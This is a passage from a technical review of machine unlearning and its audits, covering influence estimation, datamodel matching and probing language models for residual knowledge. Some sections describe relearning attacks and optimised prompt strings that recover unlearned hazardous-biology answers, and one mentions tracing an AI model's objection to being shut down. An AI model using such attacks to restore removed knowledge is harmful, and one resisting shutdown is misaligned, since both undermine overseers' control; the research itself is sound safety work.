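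The audit's bound falls so far below the certified ε because the audit always chooses the likelier of the two histories. For output perturbation at a certified ε of 10, this rule is wrong about 7% of the time in each direction. But ε also limits how much a rare, extreme result can reveal. A stricter rule would reject an empty forget set only when the model's weights lay at least four standard deviations from the centre of the curve for that history, towards the other curve. With the same number of samples, that rule would give a bound of about 7.

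In a third convex experiment, with logistic loss, the audit returned 0. The actual shift was about 0.003% of the proved bound, so there was almost nothing for it to detect. Nobody knows the corresponding shift for model clipping on CIFAR-100, so the audit result near 0 there could reflect thorough unlearning, a weak audit or both.

### Can a failed membership attack show forgetting?

Several papers from 2026 question whether membership tests suit this purpose. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an evaluator hopes for low attack success on removed records, whereas an attacker counts high success as evidence of a privacy risk. The evaluator therefore has little reason to improve the attack. Attackers also tend to work under realistic limits, such as seeing only a model's outputs. Such attacks are useful for judging a practical threat, but their failure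 is weaker evidence of deletion than the failure of a tester who can rerun the training code.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *SMI*. Many membership attacks learn to separate training records from unseen ones, and evaluators then apply them to unlearned records, which may resemble neither group. Unlearning can make the model's internal features for a record unlike those of any unseen record. The attack may still label the record "unseen", even though those features distinguish it from unseen records. Sun and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the attack's error that includes a term for the mismatch between the data the attack learned from and the unlearned records. A larger bound allows a larger error but doesn't guarantee one. Photograph A, which unlearning pushed too far, illustrates the problem more clearly. U-LiRA avoids much of this problem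 by fitting one of its curves to models that have unlearned the record.

Sun and colleagues' alternative, statistical membership inference (SMI), avoids training extra models. It takes the features that the released model computes for the forgotten records and treats their distribution as a mixture,

(1 − ρ) × training records + ρ × unseen records.

SMI estimates the degree of forgetting as the ρ that best reproduces the spread of the forgotten records' features. Resampling those records gives a range for the estimate. Sun and colleagues report that SMI outperformed all the membership attacks they compared it with.

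SMI is attractive because it avoids the repeated training that U-LiRA, KLoM and the ε audit all require. But its mixture fits poorly with the objection that motivated it, because no value of ρ can describe unlearned records if they occupy positions that neither training nor unseen records occupy. SMI also pools the records, so opposite errors on photographs A and B could cancel and produce a ρ close to 1. It may still be a useful first check, particularly for someone who has the released model but can't repeat its training. However, a high ρ gives no upper bound on ε, and a dishonest provider can defeat some verification schemes.

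## Using predictions of retraining to remove data

Audits look for influence after a company has changed its model. A prediction of retraining could help the company choose that change. If the company knew roughly what a retrained model would output for each deleted record, it could train its existing model towards those outputs. The prediction would have to be close to what retraining produces, though it would not need a proved error bound. Most of the influence estimates described so far are not close enough, but two other kinds can come closer, and they require very different amounts of computation.

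### Datamodels

A datamodel relies on measurement instead of calculus. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, notes each model's output on some input x, and fits a regression that predicts the output from the list of records in the subset. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and found that a simple sum often predicts well:

f̂(x, S) = β₀ + Σ βᵢ, summed over the records i in S.

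The regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (f̂(x, Sⱼ) − f(x, Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|,

where f(x, Sⱼ) is the actual output of the model trained on the j-th of m subsets. The last term pushes small coefficients to zero. Georgiev and colleagues need it because they fit 50,000 coefficients, one for each training image in CIFAR-10, to the outputs of only 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images.

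The same training runs can be used to estimate the effect of every record. About 10,000 of the models were trained on any given image, and about 10,000 were not. If the output varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two groups' averages has an uncertainty of 0.0014. In the earlier example, measuring the effect of a single deletion took 1,600 runs and was less precise.

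A datamodel also measures the effect of removing a record completely and training from scratch, so it avoids the errors that come from damping, unfinished training and extrapolating a slope. In the earlier example, only one patient's record contains a rare diagnosis code. The trained model gave that record log-odds of 6.9, a retrained model would give 0, and the damped influence estimate predicted a change of −0.0001. Models trained on subsets that include the record give it log-odds near 6.9, and models trained without it give 0. The datamodel's coefficient for the record is therefore about 6.9, and it correctly predicts log-odds of about 0 after deletion.

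A datamodel's predictions can be wrong because they sum the records' coefficients, which ignores interactions between records, and because the datamodel is fitted on half-size subsets. In the earlier model with ten identical records, a datamodel fitted on random halves gives each copy a coefficient of 0.0074. Deleting one copy lowers the weight by only 0.0011, so the datamodel overstates the effect of a single deletion nearly sevenfold, because each copy matters more in the random halves, where fewer others are present. The datamodel also predicts that deleting all ten copies lowers the weight by 0.074, when it actually lowers it by 0.990. Random halves almost never omit all ten, so the regression is fitted with hardly any data on that case.

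### Differentiating through the training run

Most companies cannot train thousands of models. Unrolled differentiation needs less compute. It still uses a slope, but computes it for the whole training run. Suppose step k uses step size η and a batch with Hessian Hₖ. A small displacement v of the weights before that step becomes (I − ηHₖ)v after it. A record's effect on the final weights is therefore a sum over the steps that used it, with each of its gradients multiplied by the factors from every later step.

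This calculation doesn't assume that training converged, and it accounts for when the model saw the record. But it still gives the slope at the record's full weight, while deletion reduces that weight to zero. The table applies each approach to examples from earlier sections, with cold starts and no damping. The datamodel column assumes runs that differ only in the records in question.

| Example | True change | Influence function | Exact derivative through training | Datamodel |
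|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two basins, training stopped at 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −1.8 |
| Two basins, trained to the minimum | −2.09 | −0.087 | −0.087 | −2.09 |
| Patient's weight | −6.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −6.9 |
| All ten identical records | −0.990 | −0.0098 | −0.0098 | −0.074 |

The patient's case is the most troubling for privacy. The weight for the rare code grows roughly with the logarithm of the record's share of the loss, so halving that share lowers the weight by only 0.7. Most of the fall happens as the share approaches zero, and no slope measured while the record still counts in full can predict it.

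SOURCE, the method by Bae and colleagues, approximates the unrolled calculation from a few saved copies of the model. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. If a segment has K steps, a record with average gradient g in a direction of curvature σ moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to

g · (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

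In steep directions the formula is close to g/σ, as in the influence function. In flat directions it is close to ηKg, which is the farthest K steps could have moved the weights. Bae and colleagues note that the formula behaves much like division by σ + λ with λ = 1/(ηK), so 100 steps of size 0.1 correspond to damping of 0.1. The length of training therefore sets the damping, so nobody has to choose it.

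Each later segment multiplies the effect by e^(−ηKσ) in a direction of curvature σ. With ηK = 10, almost none of an early record's effect remains where the curvature is 1, but about 90% remains where it is 0.01. SOURCE can therefore estimate the effect of removing a record from the first of several training stages. With six saved copies of the model, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence estimate. A version that first averages the weights within each segment takes less computation.

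Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. Their algorithm goes backwards through the training run, reconstructing earlier weights from stored ones instead of keeping every step in memory. They also change what is being predicted by fixing the initial weights and batch order, so that retraining on the same data always produces the same model. When they removed random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, while the best earlier method reached about 0.25. For a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97. The predicted losses were also about the right size, which is rarer than a high correlation and matters more for deletion.

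These are the best results of any gradient-based estimate in deep networks, but they cover random deletions and outputs on test examples. A deletion claim also covers the model's output on the deleted records, where memorisation makes the slope least reliable. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. They attribute this to curvature in how the output depends on the records' weights.

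MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the records' weights change the derivative only slightly, but ordinary training often isn't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point. The estimate then omits the deleted records' influence during those early steps, when training is most sensitive to small changes.

MAGIC's computation for one output takes three to five times as long as training. For a single forget set, retraining once with the same seed is faster and gives the exact answer for every output. MAGIC is useful when there are many possible forget sets, because one calculation covers them all.

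Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to share computation between outputs. They picture a table with one row per output and one column per training record. One backward pass can measure a weighted sum of rows using the same compute as a single row. An extra forward pass then measures how much of every row lies along that sum, and the method estimates each row from the parts it has measured.

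The sums can be chosen to recover the table as a whole (MAGE) or to predict each output equally well (SPELL). For 500 outputs on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images removed, SPELL's rank correlation with retraining was 0.34 after 50 passes and 0.45 after 100, compared with 0.91 when all 500 rows were computed separately. With 5% removed, the correlation for the full calculation fell to 0.78. MAGE recovered 97% of the table's total squared size in 100 passes, but its correlation was only 0.34 because a few outputs with large influences make up most of that total.

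The sketch also understates influence overall, because each estimated row is a projection of the true one and so is usually shorter and never longer. For deletion, this is the more dangerous error, since it can make data seem removed when it still shapes the model.

| Estimator | Earlier errors it avoids | Main errors left | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodel | Curvature, damping, unfinished training, extrapolation from a slope | Interactions between records, half-size subsets | 1,000 to 40,000 training runs in Georgiev and colleagues' tests, shared by all outputs |
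| SOURCE | Unfinished training, ignored training stages, hand-chosen damping | Extrapolation, approximate curvature | About six influence estimates |
| MAGIC | Those of SOURCE, approximate curvature, seed noise | Extrapolation | Three to five training runs per output |
| SPELL | As MAGIC, for the part it measures | Extrapolation, unmeasured influence | One backward and one forward pass per weighted sum |

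### The missing-targets problem

Many unlearning methods for deep networks use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, while further training protects performance on the retain set. For the patient's record, ascent lowers the log-odds from 6.9. It should stop at 0, where the model gives even odds, as it would if it had never been trained on the record. But the loss keeps rising as the log-odds fall below 0, so ascent continues until the model is confidently wrong about this patient. That error is a sign that the company tried to delete the record.

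The company doesn't know what loss a retrained model would have on each record, and that loss differs from record to record. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem. The loss on an ordinary photograph of a cat may need almost no change, because the retain set has plenty of similar cats. The loss on some retained records should also change, if the forget set had helped the model to classify them. When Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images during SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, the model's outputs on many of them first approached those of a retrained model and then moved past them, at different times for different images.

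Several recent methods use influence functions without solving this problem. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the Hessian from the influence formula to save computation. This leaves gradient ascent, which can make the model "over-forget", so the method adds corrections. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a form of the influence score for the last layer and uses it to set how strongly to apply ascent to each record. Fan, Liang and colleagues reason that the model has fitted high-scoring records most deeply. But memorised records can score low, because a nearly perfect fit leaves a tiny gradient. The scores also set only the relative strength of ascent across records, so they provide no value at which ascent should stop.

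### Fine-tuning towards predicted outputs

Georgiev and colleagues first ask what would happen if the company had the targets. Their procedure, oracle matching, fine-tunes the original model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the actual outputs of a retrained model, on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. For the patient, the squared difference is the square of the log-odds, so the pull weakens as the log-odds approach 0 and is zero at 0.

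Ridge regression shows why the forget set has to be part of the fine-tuning. Let X be the matrix of all the records, θ* the retrained weights and θₜ the weights after t steps of size η. Oracle matching then gives

θₜ − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ₀ − θ*),

so the error shrinks in every direction that any record touches. Ordinary training on the retain set has no data in the directions that only deleted records touch, and the weights move there only through the ridge penalty. In a simulation with 100 records and 400 weights, less than 0.01% of the change that retraining required lay in directions covered by the retain set. Matching outputs on the retain set alone therefore achieved almost nothing. Ordinary training did slightly better than oracle matching when the penalty was very strong and each step used all the data.

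Retraining a model to get these outputs would defeat the purpose, so Georgiev and colleagues replace them with predictions from datamodels. For an input x and forget set F, the predicted output is

h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the records i in F,

where f(x) is the original model's output. Fine-tuning towards h is datamodel matching. A classifier has one output per class, so each input needs a separate set of coefficients for each class.

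They tested both procedures on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet. The twelve forget sets included random images and groups of similar ones, such as dogs facing the same way. For each method they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones using KLoM, their measure of the distance between the two sets of outputs.

Matching the true outputs came close to retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training a new model and stopping early would take more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set. Matching predicted outputs worked nearly as well as matching true ones, and better than every earlier gradient-based method Georgiev and colleagues tried. The comparison favored the earlier methods, because the researchers tuned those separately for each forget set but kept most of their own method's settings fixed. Even so, the earlier methods often did worse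 than leaving the model unchanged.

The 5% figure covers only the fine-tuning. The main experiments also required 20,000 training runs to fit the datamodels, and the tests that varied the amount of computation used from 1,000 to 40,000. Georgiev and colleagues leave these runs out of the comparison because one set of datamodels can serve many requests. If a run on half the data takes half as much computation as a full one, the computation saved by not retraining would match that used for 1,000 runs after about 530 requests, and for 20,000 runs after about 10,500. They studied only one request at a time, and they suspect that the company would have to refit the datamodels after too many updates.

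Half of the 20,000 stored models were trained on any given record, so a company that kept them would have 10,000 more models to clean or discard when asked to delete that record. Any of the other 10,000 would satisfy the request, although with lower accuracy.

Fewer runs may be enough, since 1,000 already gave effective results. Additional runs kept improving the datamodels' predictions of the effects of random deletions, but they improved unlearning less and less. Replacing the regression with TRAK cut the computation for the predictions by a factor of a thousand. The unlearned models were then further from the retrained ones, but still closer than those produced by earlier methods. An estimate can therefore improve a deletion procedure even if it is too crude to support a deletion claim.

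MAGIC might provide better targets, and Ilyas and Engstrom name near-perfect unlearning as a possible use, but computing the targets needed to delete 100 CIFAR-10 images would take at least 63,000 training runs' worth of computation. Matching needs targets for the forget set and at least 4% of the training images, each with ten class outputs, for a total of about 21,000 outputs. SPELL would reduce the computation but greatly reduce accuracy.

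Another of their tests supports the warning about scoring records one at a time. They predicted each deleted image's output using only its self-influence, ignoring the effects of the other deleted images. This worked just as well for random forget sets, but clearly less well for groups of similar images, particularly the hardest ones. Shrinking all the coefficients by about a tenth also improved the predictions slightly, which fits the example of the identical records, where half-size subsets exaggerate the effect of a single deletion.

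Even with good targets, outputs for the worst 5% of retained and test images differed from those of retrained models, especially for the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a small sample undoes some of the original model's overfitting to the rest of the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set would still overfit to those images, so the difference could reveal that someone had edited the model.

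Close outputs also don't guarantee anything about the weights. Oracle matching seems to work because some model near the original behaves like a retrained one. An observer who can read the weights may still be able to tell that model from a retrained one, as in Guo and colleagues' toy model. Datamodel matching adds no noise to hide such differences and has no ε guarantee.

### Changing the images instead of setting a target

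In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) tested a different way of using influence estimates. They started with Deep Perturbation Learning, which makes small changes to training images and labels to improve ordinary training, and adapted it for deletion. They first estimated H⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient of the forget set. They then calculated how to alter each image's pixels so that training on it would push the weights in the estimated direction for deletion, and briefly trained the model on the altered images.

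The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, with 5,000 random images as the forget set. The table shows the first of three seeds, using the version of the method that came closest to retraining. The last column is the chance that a membership attack ranks a random deleted image above a random test image, so 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set | Membership attack |
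|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.58% | 94.39% | 0.496 |
| SalUn, which restricts updates to sensitive weights | 99.04% | 94.27% | 0.507 |
| AMUN, which trains on adversarial images with wrong labels | 99.72% | 93.47% | 0.530 |
| Influence-derived perturbation | 100.00% | 94.53% | 0.541 |

The perturbed model still classified every deleted image correctly, and it was the easiest of the four to attack. It failed the criteria for direct deletion in all three seeds. Compared with the same brief training on unaltered images, the perturbations moved the model slightly further from a retrained model in two seeds and negligibly closer in the third.

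A model retrained without the forget set still classifies 94.58% of it correctly. Accuracy is this high because the forget set was a random sample, so its images are new to the retrained model but come from the same source as the test set. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy on such a forget set equals the accuracy on new data in general. The gap between 94.58% and the test accuracy of 94.39% is well within what chance would produce with 5,000 images. Gradient ascent lowered both forget-set and test accuracy to 20%, so it had ruined the classifier. The argument doesn't extend to forget sets that are unusual or contain a whole class, where a retrained model may do much worse.

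Before running the final comparisons, Wu and colleagues found two faults in the implementation. First, the code cropped and mirrored images at random and rescaled their colours before calculating the changes, but then added those changes to the original images. A change meant for one pixel could therefore be applied to another, in the wrong units. They corrected this, and the method still failed. Second, the changes to the labels were too small to register in 32-bit numbers, so the labels did not change. Any effect credited to the new labels would have come from the extra training.

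The failure is also limited as evidence about influence functions because the solver that estimates H⁻¹g had hardly begun to converge. Its relative error was 0.985 after the 20 steps used in the experiments and 0.980 after 80, while a guess of zero would have an error of 1. The image changes from the 20-step and 80-step runs also pointed in very different directions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the direction this software produces, not an accurate influence estimate.

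### Why matching worked and the perturbations did not

The two studies used different networks and forget sets, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the difference in design probably explains much of the difference in results. Datamodel matching specifies a target output for every deleted image, and each training step corrects the remaining error, including any overshoot from the previous step. The perturbation method specifies only a direction in which to move the weights. Because the labels were unchanged, the brief training gave the model no signal to become less certain about the deleted images and no target for how much less certain to be.

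The quality of the predictions matters too. Georgiev and colleagues' predictions came from thousands of models trained without some of the images, whereas Wu and colleagues relied on a local calculation that the solver had barely started. The intermediate result with TRAK suggests that a target helps even when the prediction behind it is fairly rough. Testing matching with targets from a converged influence estimate would separate the benefit of having a target from the benefit of predicting it well.

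The evidence that datamodel matching succeeded also comes only from comparison with retrained models. The fine-tuning loss measures how closely the model matches its predicted targets, so it can reach zero even when those targets are wrong. Georgiev and colleagues could detect wrong targets because, for each forget set, they had trained 100 additional models without that data. A company handling a new removal request would have no such models unless it retrained.

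## Auditing a language model for unwanted knowledge

So far, the forget set has been a list of records known in advance. An auditor of a language model often starts instead with a piece of knowledge, such as a private address or a laboratory technique, and has to find the training documents the model learned it from.

Knowledge is harder to audit than records because the same fact may appear in a news article, a forum post and an encyclopaedia, in different words. The model may also infer a fact that no document states. If one page says that a clinic has a single surgeon and another says that Anna operates there, the model can infer that Anna is that surgeon. When a company fine-tunes somebody else's model, deleting a document from its own data may not remove a fact, because the model may have already learned it during pretraining, the much longer first stage of training on general text.

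Deleting documents and removing knowledge are different goals. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted facts from MUSE, a benchmark for language-model unlearning that uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter books. They found that about a third of the facts in the forget set also appeared in the retain set, so a model retrained without the forget set could still learn them from the retain set.

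### From an answer back to its documents

Training-data attribution suggests an audit in five steps, each of which can fail.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Query the model about the fact | The model knows the fact but refuses, or fails on this wording |
| Rank the training documents by influence on the answer | Some sources rank low, or the search covers only part of the data |
| Remove the top documents | The cutoff leaves other sources in place |
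| Retrain | The computation is unaffordable, or differences between seeds hide the effect |
| Query again | The new model answers from another source, or fails on this wording but not on others |

If the retrained model still gives the answer, the auditor can't tell whether the ranking missed a source or the model inferred the fact from documents that nobody would think to delete.

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply the ranking step to language models of this kind, with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models that influence functions had been applied to before were image models with 300 million weights. For answers such as an AI assistant's objection to being shut down, Grosse and colleagues searched at least ten million passages of pretraining text, each 512 tokens long, for those that most influenced the answer. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages mostly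 shared words with the answer. For the largest model, they shared its theme and included a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

Most influence scores are small, which is a problem for an audit that relies on deleting passages. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. None of the eight plotted queries had a passage that scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If these estimates are right, deleting a passage with a score of 0.1 would lower the answer's probability by only about 10%. For the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages, or 100,000 in a search of ten million, accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

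Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "Anna's employer is", a page containing "The clinic employs Anna" might therefore score close to zero. An auditor should ask about a fact in both directions, since a page that hardly affects one question may matter for the other.

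Nobody removed the top passages and retrained these models, and the search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data. The ranking is therefore a hypothesis about where the answers came from. A larger, fine-tuned assistant generated the answers, whereas the influence estimates are for smaller models that had only been pretrained.

### When many documents state the same fact

Researchers can check a ranking of training documents without retraining by teaching a model facts that exist nowhere else. Yu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on two kinds of invented fact. One kind defines a new function that always returns the same value. The other is a rule for sorting objects, such as one that sends stalled vehicles to a particular queue. They then asked the model about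 each fact in a format that no training document used, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that taught the fact above the rest.

Their measure is recall. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. With 50 invented functions, recall fell as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
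|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. At a recall of 0.45, an auditor who deleted the top 50 documents would leave 27 or 28 of the 50 sources in the data, and a retrained model could learn the fact from those. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents written in the same format as the questions, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, even with one source per fact. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

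BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, did well throughout without using the model. The invented functions have unique names and the rules use distinctive words, so matching text easily finds the right documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that keyword search might do less well elsewhere, but it still counts against gradient methods that they missed such obvious sources.

When 50 documents state a fact, deleting any one of them changes little, as with the ten identical records, so each should get a low influence score. Accurate scores would still rank these sources above irrelevant documents, which should score even lower. The sources drop in the ranking, reducing recall, because the noise in the other documents' scores exceeds the sources' small influence.

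Yu and colleagues attribute much of this noise to methods that score a document by averaging over all its tokens. Suppose a document has 200 tokens. The answer is one token with a score of 10, and the rest have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer adds only 0.05 to the document's average, less than the 0.07 by which such averages vary at random. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens would give about 2.9 for this document and about 2.1 for an irrelevant one, with random variation of less than 0.2.

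Selecting the top tokens helps only if the answer is among them. If the model predicts the answer with 99% confidence, the vanishing gradient of a well-learned record cuts its score from 10 to 0.1, and it drops out of the top ten. Yu and colleagues therefore combine top-token averaging with gradients of the log-odds, which don't vanish. They show the effect on a simple method that multiplies gradients together, with 50 documents per fact and the irrelevant documents included:

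| Tokens averaged | Ordinary gradients | Log-odds gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all the settings, the combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The best number of tokens was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and an auditor of real data would have no known sources to help choose it. Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, treated passages as spurious if almost all their influence came from one or two tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether these scores were errors, and such a filter might discard a genuine source whose answer is a single word.

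A higher recall means that a method finds more of the documents that state the fact, but removing those documents may not erase it. Yu and colleagues tested removal on another benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. At the largest number of deletions, switching to log-odds gradients increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. These larger drops are good evidence that the rankings find documents that matter. An auditor would still need to check each fact separately, because an average drop in accuracy does not show that any particular fact is gone.

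Keyword search can also miss influential passages. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. They measured how much one training step on the top-ranked passages changed the probability of a generated sentence. On Wikipedia, the passage ranked highest by BM25, a keyword search method, had more effect than any other method's top choice. On the literary texts, the top 20 passages from their gradient-based method changed the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25. This makes sense if style comes from many passages that share few distinctive words. Removing their method's top passages and retraining also raised the loss most, though they tested only four generated sentences.

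Text can also resemble an answer without supporting it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier wrote 3,537 fake encyclopaedia articles, along with decoys that kept the topic but left out the fact in question. Across nine language models, the best existing search method found an average of 35% of the supporting documents in its top ten results, and a ranking model trained for the task found 52%.

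### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Unwanted knowledge is sometimes more like a habit than a fact, and habits seem harder to trace to particular documents. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that nobody can answer. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour in four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They then selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking: examples that supposedly encouraged abstention, such as a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland, and examples that supposedly discouraged it.

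They then deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. Neither change had a reliable effect. The results were unstable during training, often no better than those for random examples, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights revealed no consistent trend.

Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they were attempts to answer. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast in the 7-billion-weight model's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests, where higher is safer. The original model scored 0.841. The influence-selected examples are those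 predicted to encourage refusal.

| Change to the examples | Expected effect | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | Lower | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | Higher | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite them to refuse | Higher | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite them to comply | Lower | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting the ones that supposedly caused the refusals. Rewriting the influence-selected examples to comply had by far the largest effect, but its advantage over rewriting random examples varied between benchmarks. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting either group produced almost the same score (0.334 and 0.346). Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model turn down many more harmless requests.

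Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find examples that can be used to change a behaviour, even if reweighting those examples does not show this. The comparison with random examples supports their conclusion, which is encouraging for someone who wants to use attribution to change a model. It is less encouraging for an auditor, because influence functions predict the effect of changing an example's weight, and those predictions failed. Rewriting examples also trains the model on new content, so a successful rewrite does not show that the original examples caused the behaviour.

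Deletion did reduce accuracy on FTRACE-TREX. The difference probably reflects how many training examples contribute to each kind of knowledge. A model may learn an obscure fact from only a few documents. A habit such as declining to answer could come from thousands of examples that each have a small effect, or from pretraining. In either case, deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning data would change little, even if the ranking were perfect.

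### Asking more questions

An auditor can also skip attribution and examine the model directly, most obviously by asking it questions, but a small set of questions leaves most of the forget set untested. Jiang and colleagues found that MUSE's 100 questions per collection covered only 0.8% of the facts they had extracted from the news articles and 7.1% of those from the books. Of the 2,922 book facts covered, 84% also appeared in the retain set. A correctly retrained model might know those facts, so they are poor tests of unlearning.

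Their alternative, LUCID, turns both sets of text into lists of simple facts, each linking two entities by a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". It drops any fact that appears on both lists and has a language model write roughly four questions about each remaining fact. This produced 69,609 questions on the news and 111,855 on the books.

Before unlearning, the news model gave every word of the expected answer to 33 of MUSE's 100 questions and to 4,688 of LUCID's. LUCID used almost 700 times as many questions, and the share that the model answered was 7%, compared with 33% for MUSE. Jiang and colleagues describe the higher count as a 142-fold increase in detection power. The results for the books model are a better argument for large question sets. After one unlearning method, that model answered none of MUSE's 100 questions but 1,435 of LUCID's, or 1.3%. The two results are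 compatible because 100 random questions are too few to rule out a share below about 3%.

When Jiang and colleagues did not remove the shared facts, the models appeared to remember more than three times as many answers after unlearning. But their filter removes only exact matches, so it misses facts that the retain set states in a different form. The extraction is also unreliable. In a manual check, 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts accurately reflected the text.

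A correct answer may also come from earlier training. Jiang and colleagues give as one example of retained knowledge that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472, but the model could easily have learned that date in pretraining, before it saw these news articles.

### Information in the model's internal representations

A model that doesn't give an answer may still be able to produce it. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, therefore examined the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from these numbers whether the text belongs to the forget set. On two benchmarks, probes could do this after every major unlearning method tested.

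Goel and colleagues train one probe on the original model and another on the unlearned model, and require the two to make the same predictions. They use both because a probe's success on the unlearned model alone doesn't show how much of the information was there before unlearning. They call the information that the two probes can extract under this condition residual knowledge. Since the probes predict a yes-or-no label, residual knowledge can be at most one bit per text.

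On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, an 8-billion-weight Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent. After RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the representations of forgotten text towards a random direction, it had 0.08 bits. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits. The comparison with retraining is the strongest part of the study because it suggests the probes were not merely recognising a difference in subject matter between the two sets of authors.

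Goel and colleagues also found that residual knowledge predicted whether fine-tuning could undo the unlearning. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.71 for three families of models, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership test. The residual knowledge score is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is less clear what it detects, because a high score only requires the two probes to agree in their predictions. If unlearning left a new, recognisable mark on every forgotten text, the second probe could use the mark while the first used the original memory, and the score would be high even if the facts were gone. This would still count against the retraining claim, because a retrained model has no such mark, but it would not show that the model knows the facts.

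A low score is even weaker evidence. Goel and colleagues suggest that a score near zero could serve as a certificate, but their method, like the audits of ε, gives only a lower bound. It also measures whether a text belonged to the forget set, so an auditor who cares about one phone number would need a probe for that number.

### Does the knowledge return after further training?

Relearning tests train an unlearned model a little further and check whether the removed facts come back. If the extra training does not contain those facts, their return suggests that the model had kept them in some form. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which a model unlearned with RMU answered 29.9% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly, not much better than guessing among four options.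 Further training on five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Yet RMU left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' tests, which used other data. This contrast is a reason not to rely on a low probe score alone.

Feng and colleagues argue that such tests can teach a model the answers they are meant to uncover. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors also rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about them, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Models also generally needed fewer examples to recover when the extra training used the same format as the unlearning.

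The prompt itself can supply answers. Some attacks search for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. The attack recovered the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions, which take about 1,430 bits to record, so the string could in principle contain all of them. To test whether a string can supply answers, Feng and colleagues optimised one on a model that had memorised the questions and gave it to the original model, which had not. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

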